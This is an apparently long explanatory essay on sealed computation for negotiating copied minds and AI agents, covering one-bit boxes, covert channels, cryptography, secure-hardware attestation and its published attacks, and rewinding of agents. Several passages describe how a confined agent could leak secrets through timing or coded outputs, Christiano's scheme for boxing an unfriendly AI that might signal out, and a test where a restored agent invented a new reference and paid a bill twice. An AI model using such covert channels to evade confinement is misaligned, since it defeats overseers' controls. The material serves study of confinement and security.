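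Another reader proposed simply asking the copy, which would take about ten seconds, and added that refusing to ask would show a fear that it might say no. But the spur may feel differently at the end than it did at the start. According to one comment, nobody would volunteer without already being comfortable with the idea, and a short explanation leaves little time for a change of mind. This is fairly convincing for a conversation about a party, but less so for a long negotiation, or when what happens in the box changes the spur's outlook. One reader gave the example of a religious revelation that makes someone abandon their life plans.

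How much damage a reluctant spur can do depends on the design of the box. If the box runs for a fixed time and returns one bit, the spur cannot ask for help or prolong its life by stalling. It could give the wrong answer out of spite, but it would gain nothing. In the roach motel, the copies decide when the negotiation is over, so copies that wanted to go on living could keep talking, and neither would have a reason to stop the other. A time limit agreed in advance would prevent this.

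The readers did not settle whether erasing an unwilling copy amounts to killing it. One held that an em is sentient and that others must grant its request to go on living. If this became law, the sealed box would lose its main guarantee, that secrets stay inside, because a spur with a right to leave could take them with it.

### What the offer gives away

The speaker may reveal part of a secret before the box opens. Hanson notes that suggesting a box instead of explaining is a clue, as is being willing to pay for one. Asking for access to unusual sources inside the box would be another clue.

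These clues can reveal more than the answer. Suppose the associate thinks there is a 5% chance that the former partner will be at the party. The speaker would offer a box 60% of the time if the former partner was coming, and 5% of the time otherwise. On hearing the offer, the associate should raise the probability to 0.03/(0.03 + 0.0475), or about 39%. If the box would always return "yes" when the former partner was coming, and half the time otherwise, a "yes" raises the probability further to about 56%, so most of the total increase comes from the offer.

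An offer would reveal less if people used boxes routinely, for trivial matters as well as sensitive ones. Because that would be expensive, Hanson suggests setting up prediction markets, in which traders bet on what a box would return, and running only a small percentage of the boxes. If people ran one box in twenty, they would pay about a twentieth as much for boxes, plus the cost of the market. But most answers would then be estimates by traders who had not heard the secret, and a trader who did know it might reveal it by trading.

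### Counting the bits

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a question with two equally likely answers. A result that can take *N* distinguishable values carries at most log₂*N* bits. Everything an outsider can observe about the box counts towards *N*, including things nobody meant to be part of the result, such as the running time. If observers can distinguish *n* running times, they may learn up to log₂*n* bits in addition to the answer.

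Hanson warns that the associate could use such extra bits to encode more of the speaker's secrets. He also describes a less obvious leak through caching, which keeps recently used information ready for quick access. If some sources respond faster after the box has closed, outsiders can infer that the spurs consulted them, so the spurs could encode a message in their choice of sources. He therefore recommends running every box for a standard time, letting it consult the same wide range of sources unobserved, and returning a single bit.

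The capacity of different outputs varies enormously:

| What outsiders can observe | Distinguishable results | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" or "no" | 2 | 1 bit |
| "Yes", "no" or "void" | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| A level of confidence from 0% to 100%, in whole numbers | 101 | 6.7 bits |
| "Yes" or "no", and which of 60 minutes the box stopped in | 120 | 6.9 bits |
| The answers of 20 one-bit boxes | about 1 million | 20 bits |
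| "Yes" or "no", and which of 20 sources respond faster | about 2 million | 21 bits |
| The winner among 4 bidders, and a price of up to $1 million in whole dollars | 4 million | 22 bits |
| A contract of 300 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 10¹²⁰⁰ | about 4,000 bits |

These are upper limits. If the counterpart was already 90% sure that the answer would be "yes", the answer carries less than half a bit on average. A contract also has to make sense, which limits the choice of words. But with a choice between two synonyms once in every three words, a 300-word contract could still carry 100 bits, enough to spell out about twenty letters of a secret.

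A counterpart and its spur can share a code without communicating, because both remember what the counterpart decided before the copying. A counterpart could resolve to enter twenty boxes and have each spur return one digit of a secret number. The counterpart would then learn the number, but nothing about the questions it had supposedly come to ask. A speaker therefore has to limit both the output of each box and the number of boxes it enters with the same counterpart.

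### The confinement problem

Computer scientists have studied this kind of leak since 1973, when Butler Lampson published a note on what he called the confinement problem. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) explains Lampson's example. A customer gives confidential data to a program that provides a service. The program's owner must not see the data but needs a copy of the bill. If the program writes the bill, it can hide some of the data in the exact amount charged. The bill is then a covert channel, which is something that can be used to pass information although nobody set it up for that purpose.

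Hanson's box has the same structure. The speaker is the customer, the counterpart's spur is the program that sees the data, and the counterpart is the owner who receives the bill. In Lampson's example, the customer can sometimes close the channel by writing the bill and letting the owner accept or reject it. This would not work in the box, because a verdict written by the speaker would prove nothing. Lampson also advised reducing the capacity of any channel that cannot be removed as far as the system's purpose allows. Hanson does this by cutting the output to one bit and standardising everything else, so the verdicts can leak at most one bit per box.

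Limiting the number of bits an agent can send does not necessarily limit the harm they do. Schroeder de Witt argues that an agent capable of planning can use whatever capacity remains to send the most damaging fact it has learned. One bit is enough to reveal whether someone has a particular illness or is likely to default on a loan. The sender and receiver need some shared understanding of which fact the signal refers to. The argument is conceptual, with no experiment, and concerns AI agents that have absorbed similar knowledge of the world. It applies even better to a spur and its original, because they share every memory up to the moment of copying.

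A one-bit box therefore protects some secrets much better than others. A chemical recipe that takes 10,000 bits to write down is fairly safe, because a competitor who learns one bit of it is hardly any closer to making the product. A firm hiding its insolvency has far less protection, because the counterpart could decide before entering the box that its spur will answer "no" if the firm is insolvent, whatever question the firm has agreed to discuss. A cautious speaker should assume that the counterpart may get an answer to the most harmful yes-or-no question about the speaker's secrets.

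### What a verdict leaves open

Even if the box works perfectly, it proves only that a reason convinced a copy, not that anyone will later keep an agreement. In the exchange of measurements, the agent's spur may honestly report that the agent intends to send its data, but the spur knows only what the agent intended when the operator made the copy. Once the counterpart has heard "yes" and sent its own file, the original still gains by cheating.

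Evidence of past conduct would reveal more about the agent's disposition. Hanson imagines a candidate proving to a jury of voters that he really wants to help them, by letting the jurors watch everything he has done for the last few months. The jurors' copies could check whether the candidate had been honest and generous during that time, but they could not watch him hold power, which might present temptations that never arose before the election.

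In the roach motel, the decision to comply is even more clearly up to the originals, because the copies only produce a text for them to sign. An original may refuse to sign, or sign and later break the agreement. It may also struggle to judge when the agreement has stopped serving its purpose, since it never learned why its spur accepted the terms. The associate who was told to avoid the party has a similar problem if the host moves it to the following night. The former partner may be unable to come then, but the associate has no way of knowing that this matters.

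## What keeps the box sealed, and what does its signature prove?

The sealed boxes that Hanson and Arenamontanus describe both need an operator, who could read every secret in the box or report a result that the copies never reached. The parties can choose an operator they trust, or use cryptography or special hardware to limit what the operator can see and change.

### A trusted third party

The arbitration firm in the roach motel is a trusted third party. Both sides give it their secrets, and it runs the program they agreed on and announces the result. This requires almost no extra computation, so it works for a program of any size, including a large language model or an emulated brain. The firm can also make an exchange fair. In the exchange of measurements, it could wait until it has both files and test them before passing them on.

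The parties have to trust the firm running the box completely. It could sell their secrets, run a different program or keep a copy of their minds, and they might never find out. Its signature on the result proves only that the firm issued it. A firm with many customers has a reputation to protect, but that is a weak safeguard against a leak that nobody can trace.

### Splitting the secrets

In secure multi-party computation, the parties compute the result together, and no single machine holds all the secrets. The computer scientist Andrew Yao introduced the problem in 1982 with the example of two millionaires who want to learn which is richer without revealing their wealth.

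One method splits every secret number into random parts. Suppose two agents have budgets of 620 and 540 and want to know whether they can jointly afford something that costs 1,000. They keep only the last four digits of every sum. The first agent splits 620 into 7,187 and 3,433, which add up to 10,620, and sends 3,433 to the second agent. The second agent splits 540 into 905 and 9,635 and sends 905 to the first. Either part on its own is a random number that reveals nothing about the budget. The first agent adds the parts it now holds and gets 8,092, and the second gets 3,068. These add up to the total budget, 1,160, but neither agent knows the total. In further steps, they compare the hidden total with 1,000, which gives each agent part of the answer. They then combine these parts and learn that the answer is "yes".

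The secrets can also be minds. While two spurs talk in such a box, each machine holds only random-looking parts of both. If there are two parties, each has to trust only its own machine and the mathematics.

Adding hidden numbers takes no communication, but multiplying or comparing them usually does, and a large neural network performs billions of multiplications for every word it produces. Two systems for running language models in this way, PUMA (Dong and colleagues, 2023) and BumbleBee (Lu and colleagues, 2025), took about 5 to 15 minutes to produce one token, which is a word or piece of a word, with a model of 7 billion parameters, mostly weights. At that speed, a 300-word reply would take more than a day. Both systems also assume that the parties follow the protocol, though they may try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. Protecting against a party that sends false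 messages takes more computation and communication.

Multi-party computation also cannot make every exchange fair, because one party may see the result first and then stop responding. A 1986 paper by the computer scientist Richard Cleve implies that no two-party protocol can prevent this for every task. If the agents used multi-party computation to swap files, the one that received its file first could leave the other with nothing.

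### Computing on encrypted data

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a machine run a program on encrypted data without decrypting it. The result is also encrypted, and only someone with the secret key can read it. The cryptographer Craig Gentry constructed the first such scheme in 2009.

A toy version shows how this is possible, though its numbers are so small that anyone could find the key. The key is an odd number, here 101. To encrypt a bit (0 or 1), one adds a small even number, called noise, and a multiple of the key. So 1 might become 1 + 4 + 707 = 712, or 1 + 2 + 404 = 407. To decrypt, one divides by 101 and looks at the remainder, which is odd if the bit was 1 and even if it was 0.

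Someone without the key can still calculate with the encrypted bits. Multiplying 712 by 407 gives 289,784, which leaves a remainder of 15 when divided by the key. The remainder is odd, so the result decrypts to 1, which is correct because 1 × 1 = 1. Adding the two numbers gives 1,119, which leaves a remainder of 8. This is even, so the result decrypts to 0, which is correct because 1 + 1 = 0 in single-bit arithmetic. Any computation can be built from adding and multiplying bits.

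But the noise grows. The multiplication turned remainders of 5 and 3 into 15, and once the true value passes 101, decryption can give the wrong answer. Gentry solved this by running the decryption procedure itself on encrypted data, with an encrypted copy of the key. This produces a fresh encryption of the same bit with less noise, but repeating it throughout a long computation takes a lot of computing power.

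Estimates of the overall slowdown range from a thousandfold to a millionfold. *THOR* (Moon, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) took about 10 minutes on one graphics processor to run 128 tokens of text through BERT-base, which has only 110 million parameters, far fewer than the language models people now use as agents.

*Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (Christiano, 2010) proposed an early use of homomorphic encryption for a mind that nobody trusts. Its example is Hal, an AI that might be able to design a safe successor but might also do enormous damage if it could affect the world. The operator runs Hal in encrypted form and keeps the key well away. If Hal could send any detectable signal, even through the heat or radio waves the computer gives off, an observer could use it to tell Hal from a harmless program, which would break the encryption.

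When Hal finishes, an encrypted test checks whether its output is the code of an AI that meets a formal standard of safety. The operator decrypts one bit, the test's verdict. If the verdict is yes, the operator runs the new AI, also in encrypted form, and decrypts only its output. Christiano thought the test was the weak point, not the encryption. One commenter doubted that people could verify a mind built by a hostile superintelligence before they could build a safe one themselves.

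Christiano wanted to protect the world from the mind in the box. In a negotiation, the minds also need protection from the parties outside, because whoever holds the secret key can decrypt everything. The parties would have to split that key so that they could decrypt only by working together. They would also need proof that the operator ran the agreed program, because anyone with the public key can encrypt the word "yes" without running anything.

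Both cryptographic methods help with one of the leaks that worried Hanson. A machine that cannot read the data cannot stop early when the data would allow it, so the running time need not depend on the secrets. But both methods are still very inefficient. ARIA's *Scaling Trust*, a plan for a research programme at a British public funding agency, describes this kind of cryptography as not yet practical for many applications, and secure hardware as already practical but with weaker guarantees.

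### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor built so that the machine's owner can neither read nor alter the programs running in it. The processor encrypts whatever these programs write to memory and decrypts it only inside the chip. The owner should therefore see only scrambled data, but can still switch the machine off. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system.

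Large language models mostly run on graphics processors, and *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes how Nvidia extended this protection to its Hopper chips. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek and colleagues (2025) found that the protection reduced Llama 2 models' output in tokens per second by less than 10% on Intel processors and by 4–8% on an Nvidia graphics processor.

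The parties no longer have to trust the operator with their secrets, but they must trust the chip's maker to have designed the chip well and to guard its keys. They can do little to check this. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of Nvidia's system, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

### From the manufacturer's key to the result

A remote counterpart needs evidence that the machine ran the agreed program. The chip provides this through attestation, a signed statement of exactly which program it is running.

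Suppose that the two agents in the exchange of measurements agree on a program that tests one agent's file and outputs "yes" if the data are sound. The agent has already published a hash of its file, which is the kind of short result that people publish in a cryptographic commitment. The counterpart sends the box a random number, so that nobody can present an old result as new. The chain from the manufacturer to the result has six links:

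1. The manufacturer has a secret signing key, and everyone knows the matching public key. With the secret key, it signs a certificate for the key of each genuine chip.
2. The chip holds its own secret key, which should never leave it.
3. When the box starts, the chip computes a hash of the program it has loaded. This hash is called the measurement.
4. The program reads the agent's file, computes its hash and runs the test.
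5. The program computes one more hash, from the file's hash, the counterpart's random number and the result "yes", and gives it to the chip.
6. The chip signs a report that contains the measurement and this last hash.

Real systems often put more keys between the manufacturer's key and the one that signs the report, but they work on the same principle. The counterpart checks the certificate with the manufacturer's public key and the report with the chip's. It hashes its own copy of the agreed program and compares the result with the measurement. Then it recomputes the last hash from the file's published hash, its own random number and "yes". If the agent had changed a single character of the program or the file, the hashes would not match.

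The measurement has to cover everything that determines how the program behaves. For a language model, this includes the weights. If the chip measured only a small program that loads its weights from a separate file, the measurement would be the same whichever mind the program loaded.

A hash hides a long, unpredictable file much better than it hides a short secret. If the input is a price of up to $1 million in whole dollars, anyone can hash all one million possibilities and see which one matches. The program should therefore add a long random number to the input before hashing it, as in a cryptographic commitment.

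### What a verifier may conclude

If the hardware is sound and every check succeeds, the counterpart can conclude that this program gave this result on these inputs. Attestation can also help show that the mind examined is the one that will act, because the counterpart can ask for a new report before the agent acts and compare the measurements. But a chip usually measures a program when it starts, so an agent that keeps learning as it runs may come to decide differently while its measurement stays the same.

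The signature shows which program produced the output. It doesn't show that the program is honest, because a program that outputs "yes" whatever the file contains can get an equally valid signature. The counterpart therefore has to read the program before relying on its output. It can do this if the program is a short test of data. If the program is an opaque mind, the counterpart learns which mind produced the answer, but not how that mind tends to act.

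The inputs may also be false. If the measurements came from a broken instrument, the file will still have the right hash, and its errors may be too regular for the test to detect. The instrument could sign its own readings, but then the counterpart would have to trust the instrument and whoever set it up.

The counterpart also cannot conclude that no other copy exists. A chip can report what it is running, but not what other machines are running. A signed statement that the box has erased a spur proves at most that this copy of the spur is gone. The owner may also restart the box from a saved state and try different inputs, unless its design prevents this.

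Attestation may not even show which machine is at the other end of a connection. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports on work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection. With all seven, a client could check a genuine box and still encrypt its data for a malicious machine. A spur sent over such a connection could arrive on a computer whose owner can read it.

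### Proving what a neural network computed

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The owner of a neural network can commit cryptographically to its weights, then prove that a network with those weights produced a particular output from a particular input. The verifier never sees the weights and doesn't have to trust a chip or its maker.

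Such proofs work because checking a calculation can take much less work than repeating it. Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Suppose the owner claims that *A* × *B* = *C*, where each matrix has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. Repeating the calculation in the ordinary way takes a trillion multiplications. The verifier can instead choose a random column of numbers, *r*, and check whether *A*(*Br*) equals *Cr*, which takes about 300 million multiplications. If *C* is wrong anywhere, the two results will almost certainly differ, provided that the verifier draws the numbers in *r* from a large enough range and the owner fixed *C* before seeing *r*.

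Practical proof systems use related random tests on numbers that the owner has committed to but not revealed. They usually replace the verifier's random choices with a hash of everything the owner has committed to so far. The owner cannot choose this hash freely, and anyone can check the finished proof without exchanging messages with the owner.

Producing a proof takes far longer than running the network. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reported proofs for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in under 25 seconds. *zkPyTorch* (Xie, Lu and colleagues, 2025) needed about 150 seconds per token for a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. At that rate, a 400-token reply would take nearly 17 hours. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) used graphics processors to prove a run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes, with a proof smaller than 200 kilobytes. Kimi K2, the model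 behind the agents in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment, has about a trillion parameters.

A zero-knowledge proof cannot by itself keep both sides' secrets in a negotiation, because whoever produces the proof normally has to know all the inputs. It is more useful when only one side has a secret. In the exchange of measurements, the agent could run the agreed test on its own computer and prove that the answer was "yes" without showing anyone the data. The proof only has to cover the test, which may be a much smaller program than the agent.

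The proof also covers only the inputs specified in it, so a proof about a rehearsal does not rule out a hidden disposition to cheat in the real exchange.

### Attacks on secure hardware

Secure hardware is the only method that hides the secrets from the operator and still runs a large language model at nearly full speed. But it has protected secrets poorly against people who can open the machine. In 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board placed between the processor and its memory. KU Leuven announced that its researchers and colleagues in Birmingham had used one of these attacks, Battering RAM, to extract sensitive data from protected Intel and AMD servers without leaving a trace.

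The other two attacks extracted the keys that sign attestations. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University took such a key from an Intel server. Chuang, Seto and colleagues, in *TEE.fail*, then did the same on newer machines with every security update. They also ran programs without protection while presenting a valid Nvidia attestation from a different computer. They built their equipment for less than $1,000, though earlier work had estimated that equipment for this kind of attack would cost about $170,000.

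A stolen attestation key does more damage than a stolen secret. Whoever has the key can sign a report about a box that never existed, with any program and any result, and the report will pass all of the counterpart's checks.

In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) forged reports without stealing a key. They started their own virtual machine on an Intel server and replaced its recorded measurement with that of a legitimate program. The chip then signed the false measurement, so a virtual machine with a backdoor could pass as a trusted one. The attacker needs brief physical access to the server once and can do the rest in software.

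Some attacks published in 2026 don't require physical access to the server. The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026) describes a flaw that lets a server's operator run malicious code inside a protected virtual machine. Tom's Hardware reports on an attack called Fabricked, which gives the operator full access to protected memory and the ability to forge AMD's attestation reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) shows how software alone can extract the root secret behind the attestation key of AMD's EPYC Milan processors, an older generation of server chips.

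The attacks differ in what they cost and in whether the makers offered a repair:

| Attack | What it broke | Access and equipment | Makers' response | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Protected memory on Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Physical access; under €50 | Outside the scope of protection | KU Leuven |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX attestation | Physical access; under $1,000 | Outside the scope of protection | SecurityWeek |
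| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel attestation keys, secret keys in AMD machines, reliance on Nvidia attestation | Physical access and control of the operating system; under $1,000 | Outside the scope of protection | Chuang and colleagues |
| StackWarp (2026) | Programs in AMD SEV-SNP machines | Control of the server's software | Updates | The Hacker News |
| Fabricked (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP memory and attestation | Control of the server's software | Updates | Tom's Hardware |
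| DDRop (2026) | Intel TDX memory and attestation; more limited effects on AMD | Brief physical access and control of the server's software; $159 in parts | Outside the scope of protection | De Meulemeester and colleagues |

AMD and Intel have consistently said that physical attacks fall outside what their products protect against. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no countermeasures to TEE.fail because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. Intel gave the same reason for not registering WireTap and Battering RAM as vulnerabilities, though it pointed to an optional memory setting on newer chips that gives more protection against Battering RAM. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that both companies responded the same way to DDRop.

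A software update cannot fix the underlying weaknesses. The designers gave up some of the safeguards in earlier chips to protect the large memories of modern servers at high speed. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, so an observer can look for repeats, and the processor cannot check whether the data it reads back is the latest version. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that changing how these chips encrypt memory requires new hardware. Chuang and colleagues expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

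### Who should keep the machine

The exclusion of physical attacks matters a great deal in a negotiation, because one of the parties may own the machine. Suppose the counterpart thinks there is a 50% chance that the agent's data are sound, and then receives a signed "yes" from a machine on the agent's premises, running a test that makes no mistakes. If nobody could forge the signature, the "yes" would prove that the data are sound. If one in four agents with bad data would forge it, the probability that the data are sound is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.125), or 80%. That is below the 83% that the counterpart needs before sending its own file if it stands to lose 10 by cooperating alone.

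The parties can reduce this risk by putting the machine somewhere neither of them controls. Intel advises anyone who relies on an attestation to find out how well the platform is physically protected, and says a platform's owner can show which machines it controls. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only particular chips known to be in secure places. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation endorse the machines it runs.

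This brings back a trusted third party, but with a smaller task. A data centre that only has to keep people away from the machine does not need to have access to the secrets or understand the negotiation. It is still a single point of failure, since De Meulemeester and colleagues list rogue technicians, tampering during delivery and pressure from the authorities among the ways an attacker could reach a server. The parties could make an attack harder by splitting a secret across several secure machines controlled by different operators.

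They can also match the method to the stakes, as ARIA recommends, by using secure hardware where little is at risk, and cryptography where much is at risk and the program is small or doesn't need to run fast. A negotiation between two spurs is currently much too large for multi-party computation. But checking whether a buyer's highest price exceeds a seller's lowest takes a single comparison, which two ordinary computers can do in well under a second without either price leaving its owner in readable form.

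## What can the owner of the hardware do to a mind that can be copied?

The owner of a machine can learn a copy's secret without reading its memory, by running the copy more than once. Encryption and secure hardware hide what a mind contains, but do not by themselves limit how often it runs. They also do little to help a copy find out where it is running. A mind's ability to be copied becomes a weakness when it negotiates with the owner of the machine that runs it.

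### Finding a secret price in seven runs

Suppose a seller sends a spur to negotiate in a box on the buyer's machine. The spur will accept any price of 37 or more. The buyer knows only that this minimum, the reserve price, is a whole number from 1 to 100. The buyer saves the spur's state before making an offer and restores it after each answer, so the spur hears every offer as if it were the first. This is called rewinding. By always offering a price near the middle of the remaining range, the buyer roughly halves the range each time:

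| Run | Offer | Answer | Possible reserve prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Accept | 1–50 |
| 2 | 25 | Refuse | 26–50 |
| 3 | 38 | Accept | 26–38 |
| 4 | 32 | Refuse | 33–38 |
| 5 | 35 | Refuse | 36–38 |
| 6 | 37 | Accept | 36–37 |
| 7 | 36 | Refuse | 37 |

Seven runs are always enough to find the lowest price the spur will accept, because seven yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2⁷ = 128 values. Suppose the goods are worth 37 to the seller and 77 to the buyer. A price of 57 would split the gain equally, leaving each side 20 better off. But after the seventh run, the buyer can restore the spur once more, offer 37 and keep the whole gain of 40. Limiting the box to one bit of output per run does not prevent this if the buyer decides how many times to run it.

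The same search works badly on someone who remembers it. A seller with a reserve price of 37 could refuse 50 and 75 and then accept 88, and the buyer would conclude that the reserve price was at least 76. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014), in *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, studied the reverse case, in which a seller searches for the most a buyer will pay. They point out that a buyer who expects further offers can, with a single lie, push the price below half of what the goods are worth to her. They propose repeating every refused price for several rounds, so that a buyer who prefers to gain now rather than later loses more by lying. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2013) shows that the seller's learning depends on the buyer having some such preference. A rewound spur has no later rounds to gain from, so it has no reason to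 refuse a good offer unless it suspects what the host is doing.

A spur that does suspect rewinding can follow a fixed rule, such as refusing every offer below 60. The buyer's search then finds 60 instead of 37, but the seller loses every honest buyer who would have paid between 37 and 59. The spur also has to keep to the rule whatever the buyer says, which is hard when the buyer can try a new argument in every run. If each argument has an independent 1% chance of persuading the spur, 300 runs give the buyer a 95% chance of finding one that works. The buyer can then use that argument on the original, who has never heard it.

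Rewinding also makes the verdicts of Hanson's one-bit box less reliable. In an earlier example, a spur said "yes" to 90% of sound reasons and 20% of unsound ones, so a "yes" raised the probability that a reason was sound from 50% to 82%. Suppose the speaker owns the machine, reruns the box up to ten times with different wording, and reports only the first "yes". If the spur's mistakes are independent, 89% of unsound reasons now get a "yes", and the probability that a reason is sound after a "yes" is only 53%. The signature on the output can still be genuine, because it covers only the reported result and not the discarded ones.

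Being easy to run in advance can also help a mind if its counterpart doesn't trust it. In an example from *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023), Alice considers letting a company's AI manage her savings of $100,000. Cooperation would earn each side $25,000, but the AI could take everything, so she stays away. If she can pay $7,000 to run the AI in a sandbox first, there is an equilibrium in which the company cooperates 93% of the time and Alice runs the simulation five times in six. On average, she then gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000. This works only if the AI cannot tell the simulation from the real transaction, or cannot act on the difference. But Kovařík and colleagues prove that simulation benefits only the simulator in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Haggling over a price is close to zero-sum once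 both sides want the deal. They also give an example in which simulation harms both players, because cooperation depends on the simulated player's privacy.

### Rewinding, parallel copies and imitation

The host can start many spurs from the same saved state and make each a different offer, instead of restoring one spur again and again. With 99 copies, the host learns the reserve price in one round. With nine at a time, it needs two rounds. It offers the first nine copies 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 90, which leaves ten possible prices, and then uses nine more copies to find the right one.

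Rewinding a program and running a second copy of it give the host the same information. *The Forking Way* (2024) describes both methods for any program that updates its state. Let *f*(*s*, *i*) be the state that follows when a program in state *s* receives input *i*. A program that starts in *s*₀ and receives *i*₁ and then *i*₂ should end in *f*(*f*(*s*₀, *i*₁), *i*₂), so that its second answer takes the first input into account. A host that rewinds the program gets *f*(*s*₀, *i*₁), restores *s*₀, and then gets *f*(*s*₀, *i*₂). A host that runs a second copy gets the same two states side by side. The choice of method still matters for defence, because a program that can detect a return to an old state may not detect a second copy.

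The host can also record a mind's answers and train another model to predict them. This model would be less reliable than a copy, and one short negotiation would provide little to train on. But a mind that has made thousands of deals leaves a long record, and a host that already has a good model of how similar minds behave may need fewer examples. Limiting how many times the host can run the mind doesn't prevent this, because the host can train on every answer the mind gives in honest business. The mind can only say less, or deal with parties it expects not to keep records.

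Rewinding is already a routine feature of software agents. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, note that LangGraph, Cursor, Claude Code and Google's ADK, all tools for building or running such agents, let an operator return an agent to an earlier checkpoint to recover from errors or explore alternatives. Rewinding an agent does not undo what it has done elsewhere. In their test, an agent paid a bill and crashed, and the software restored it to the moment before payment. The agent then paid again with a new reference number it had made up, so the simulated bank processed this as a separate payment. The bill was paid twice in all ten trials with a restored agent and in none of the ten without.

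### Counters and outside records

A program can detect rewinding if it has access to something the host cannot rewind, such as a monotonic counter, a piece of hardware that holds a number and can only increase it. Suppose the counter stands at 12 when a spur receives an offer. Before answering, the program that runs the spur raises the counter to 13 and marks its saved state with the same number. If the host later restores a state marked 12, the program reads 13 from the counter and refuses to continue. The program has to run in secure hardware, or the host could remove the check.

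*CRISP* (2024) reports that Intel offered such counters for SGX on some processors, but that they were too slow and allowed too few uses to be practical. The counters in trusted platform modules, security chips found in many computers, have the same problems. A long conversation would require increasing the counter with every message.

A counter also does not protect against parallel copies if the program checks it only at startup. Briongos, Karame and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications*, examined 72 applications designed for SGX and found 14 vulnerable to cloning. Three of the 14 already used counters against rewinding. SGX prevents the host from copying a running program's protected memory or opening its saved data on another machine. But the host can start any number of instances of the program on one machine, and each can read what the others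 have saved. An attacker could use this to get around a password manager's limit on guesses, for example. Briongos and colleagues had earlier built a detector that lets a program detect other instances of itself, because they compete for the same part of the processor's fast memory. They add that hardware counters are not available for SGX in the cloud.

The remaining option is to rely on a third party, as 11 of the 72 applications do. In nine of those, the third party is a ledger that many computers maintain together. For a negotiation, the third party could sign each offer along with its position in the conversation, and never sign two different offers for the same position. The spur would answer only signed offers. If the host rewound the spur, it could present only the old signed offer, and would get the old answer again. This also works against parallel copies. The third party never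 has to see the price, since it can sign a cryptographic commitment to the offer.

Outside records also help enforce single-use permissions. Zheng and colleagues describe an employee who gets a manager's approval to delete one customer's data. The approval is a digital token that should work once, and the agent uses it to delete the data. The employee then rewinds the agent to the moment after approval, when it still holds the token and has no memory of using it, and tells it to delete another customer's data. When the simulated server checked only the token's signature, both attempts succeeded. When the server kept a list of used tokens, it rejected every attempt.

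### Programs that run only once

In *One-Time Programs* (2008), Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum asked whether a program could enforce such a limit without contacting anyone. A one-time program lets its holder learn the output for one input of their choice, but reveals nothing more about its outputs for other inputs. Software alone cannot do this, because whoever receives the program can copy it before running it, then run the copy on a different input. Stronger encryption would not help, because the attacker does not need to break it.

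Their solution adds a device called a one-time memory, which stores two secret keys. The holder enters 0 or 1, and the device releases the matching key and never releases the other. It needs a single tamper-proof bit, which changes from 0 to 1 on first use and can't be changed back. The device does no other computation, so it should be easier to protect than a whole processor.

Suppose the buyer may ask the seller's program about a price of either 30 or 60. The seller encrypts "refuse", the answer for 30, with one key and "accept", the answer for 60, with another. The seller gives both encrypted answers to the buyer and puts the keys in a one-time memory. If the buyer enters 1 to ask about 60, the device releases the key that opens "accept". The buyer can copy the encrypted answers as often as it likes, but it can never open the answer for 30.

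For larger programs, Goldwasser and colleagues build on Andrew Yao's garbled circuit, which scrambles an entire calculation so that someone with one key for each bit of the input can compute the output for that input only. A price from 1 to 100 takes seven bits, so a program that compares one offer with the reserve price needs about seven devices. The buyer learns only one of the seven answers it needs to find the reserve price.

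Whole minds are much harder to protect in this way. A 300-word message is about 4,000 bits and would take thousands of devices, and the seller would have to scramble the mind's entire calculation again for each reply. *One-Time Programs* (2022), a blog post on later work with the same title, says that the hardware the theory requires does not exist. It describes an attempt to use security hardware already found in phones and cloud services instead.

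Nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, but *Quantum One-Time Programs, Revisited* (2024) explains that quantum states alone cannot provide one-time programs for deterministic functions, which always give the same output for the same input. A rule that accepts any price of 37 or more is such a function. *Quantum One-Time Memories from Stateless Hardware* (2025) combines quantum states with trusted hardware that stores nothing between uses, so there is nothing to rewind. This construction assumes that an attacker can send the hardware only ordinary queries, not quantum ones.

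### A proof can survive rewinding

Rewinding also breaks many zero-knowledge proofs. *Identification Protocols Secure against Reset Attacks* (Bellare, Fischlin and colleagues, 2001) shows how this happens with a standard way of proving one's identity. The prover has a secret number *s*, and everyone knows *N* and the remainder *u* that *s*² leaves when divided by *N*. In practice, *N* is so large that nobody can work out *s* from *u*. To use small numbers as an example, if *N* is 77 and *s* is 10, then *u* is 23.

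1. The prover picks a random number *r*, here 6, and sends the remainder of *r*², which is 36.
2. The verifier replies with 0 or 1.
3. If the reply is 0, the prover sends *r*, which is 6. If it is 1, the prover sends the remainder of *r* × *s*, which is 60.
4. The verifier squares the answer and compares remainders. For 60, both 60² and 36 × 23 leave 58, so the answer is correct.

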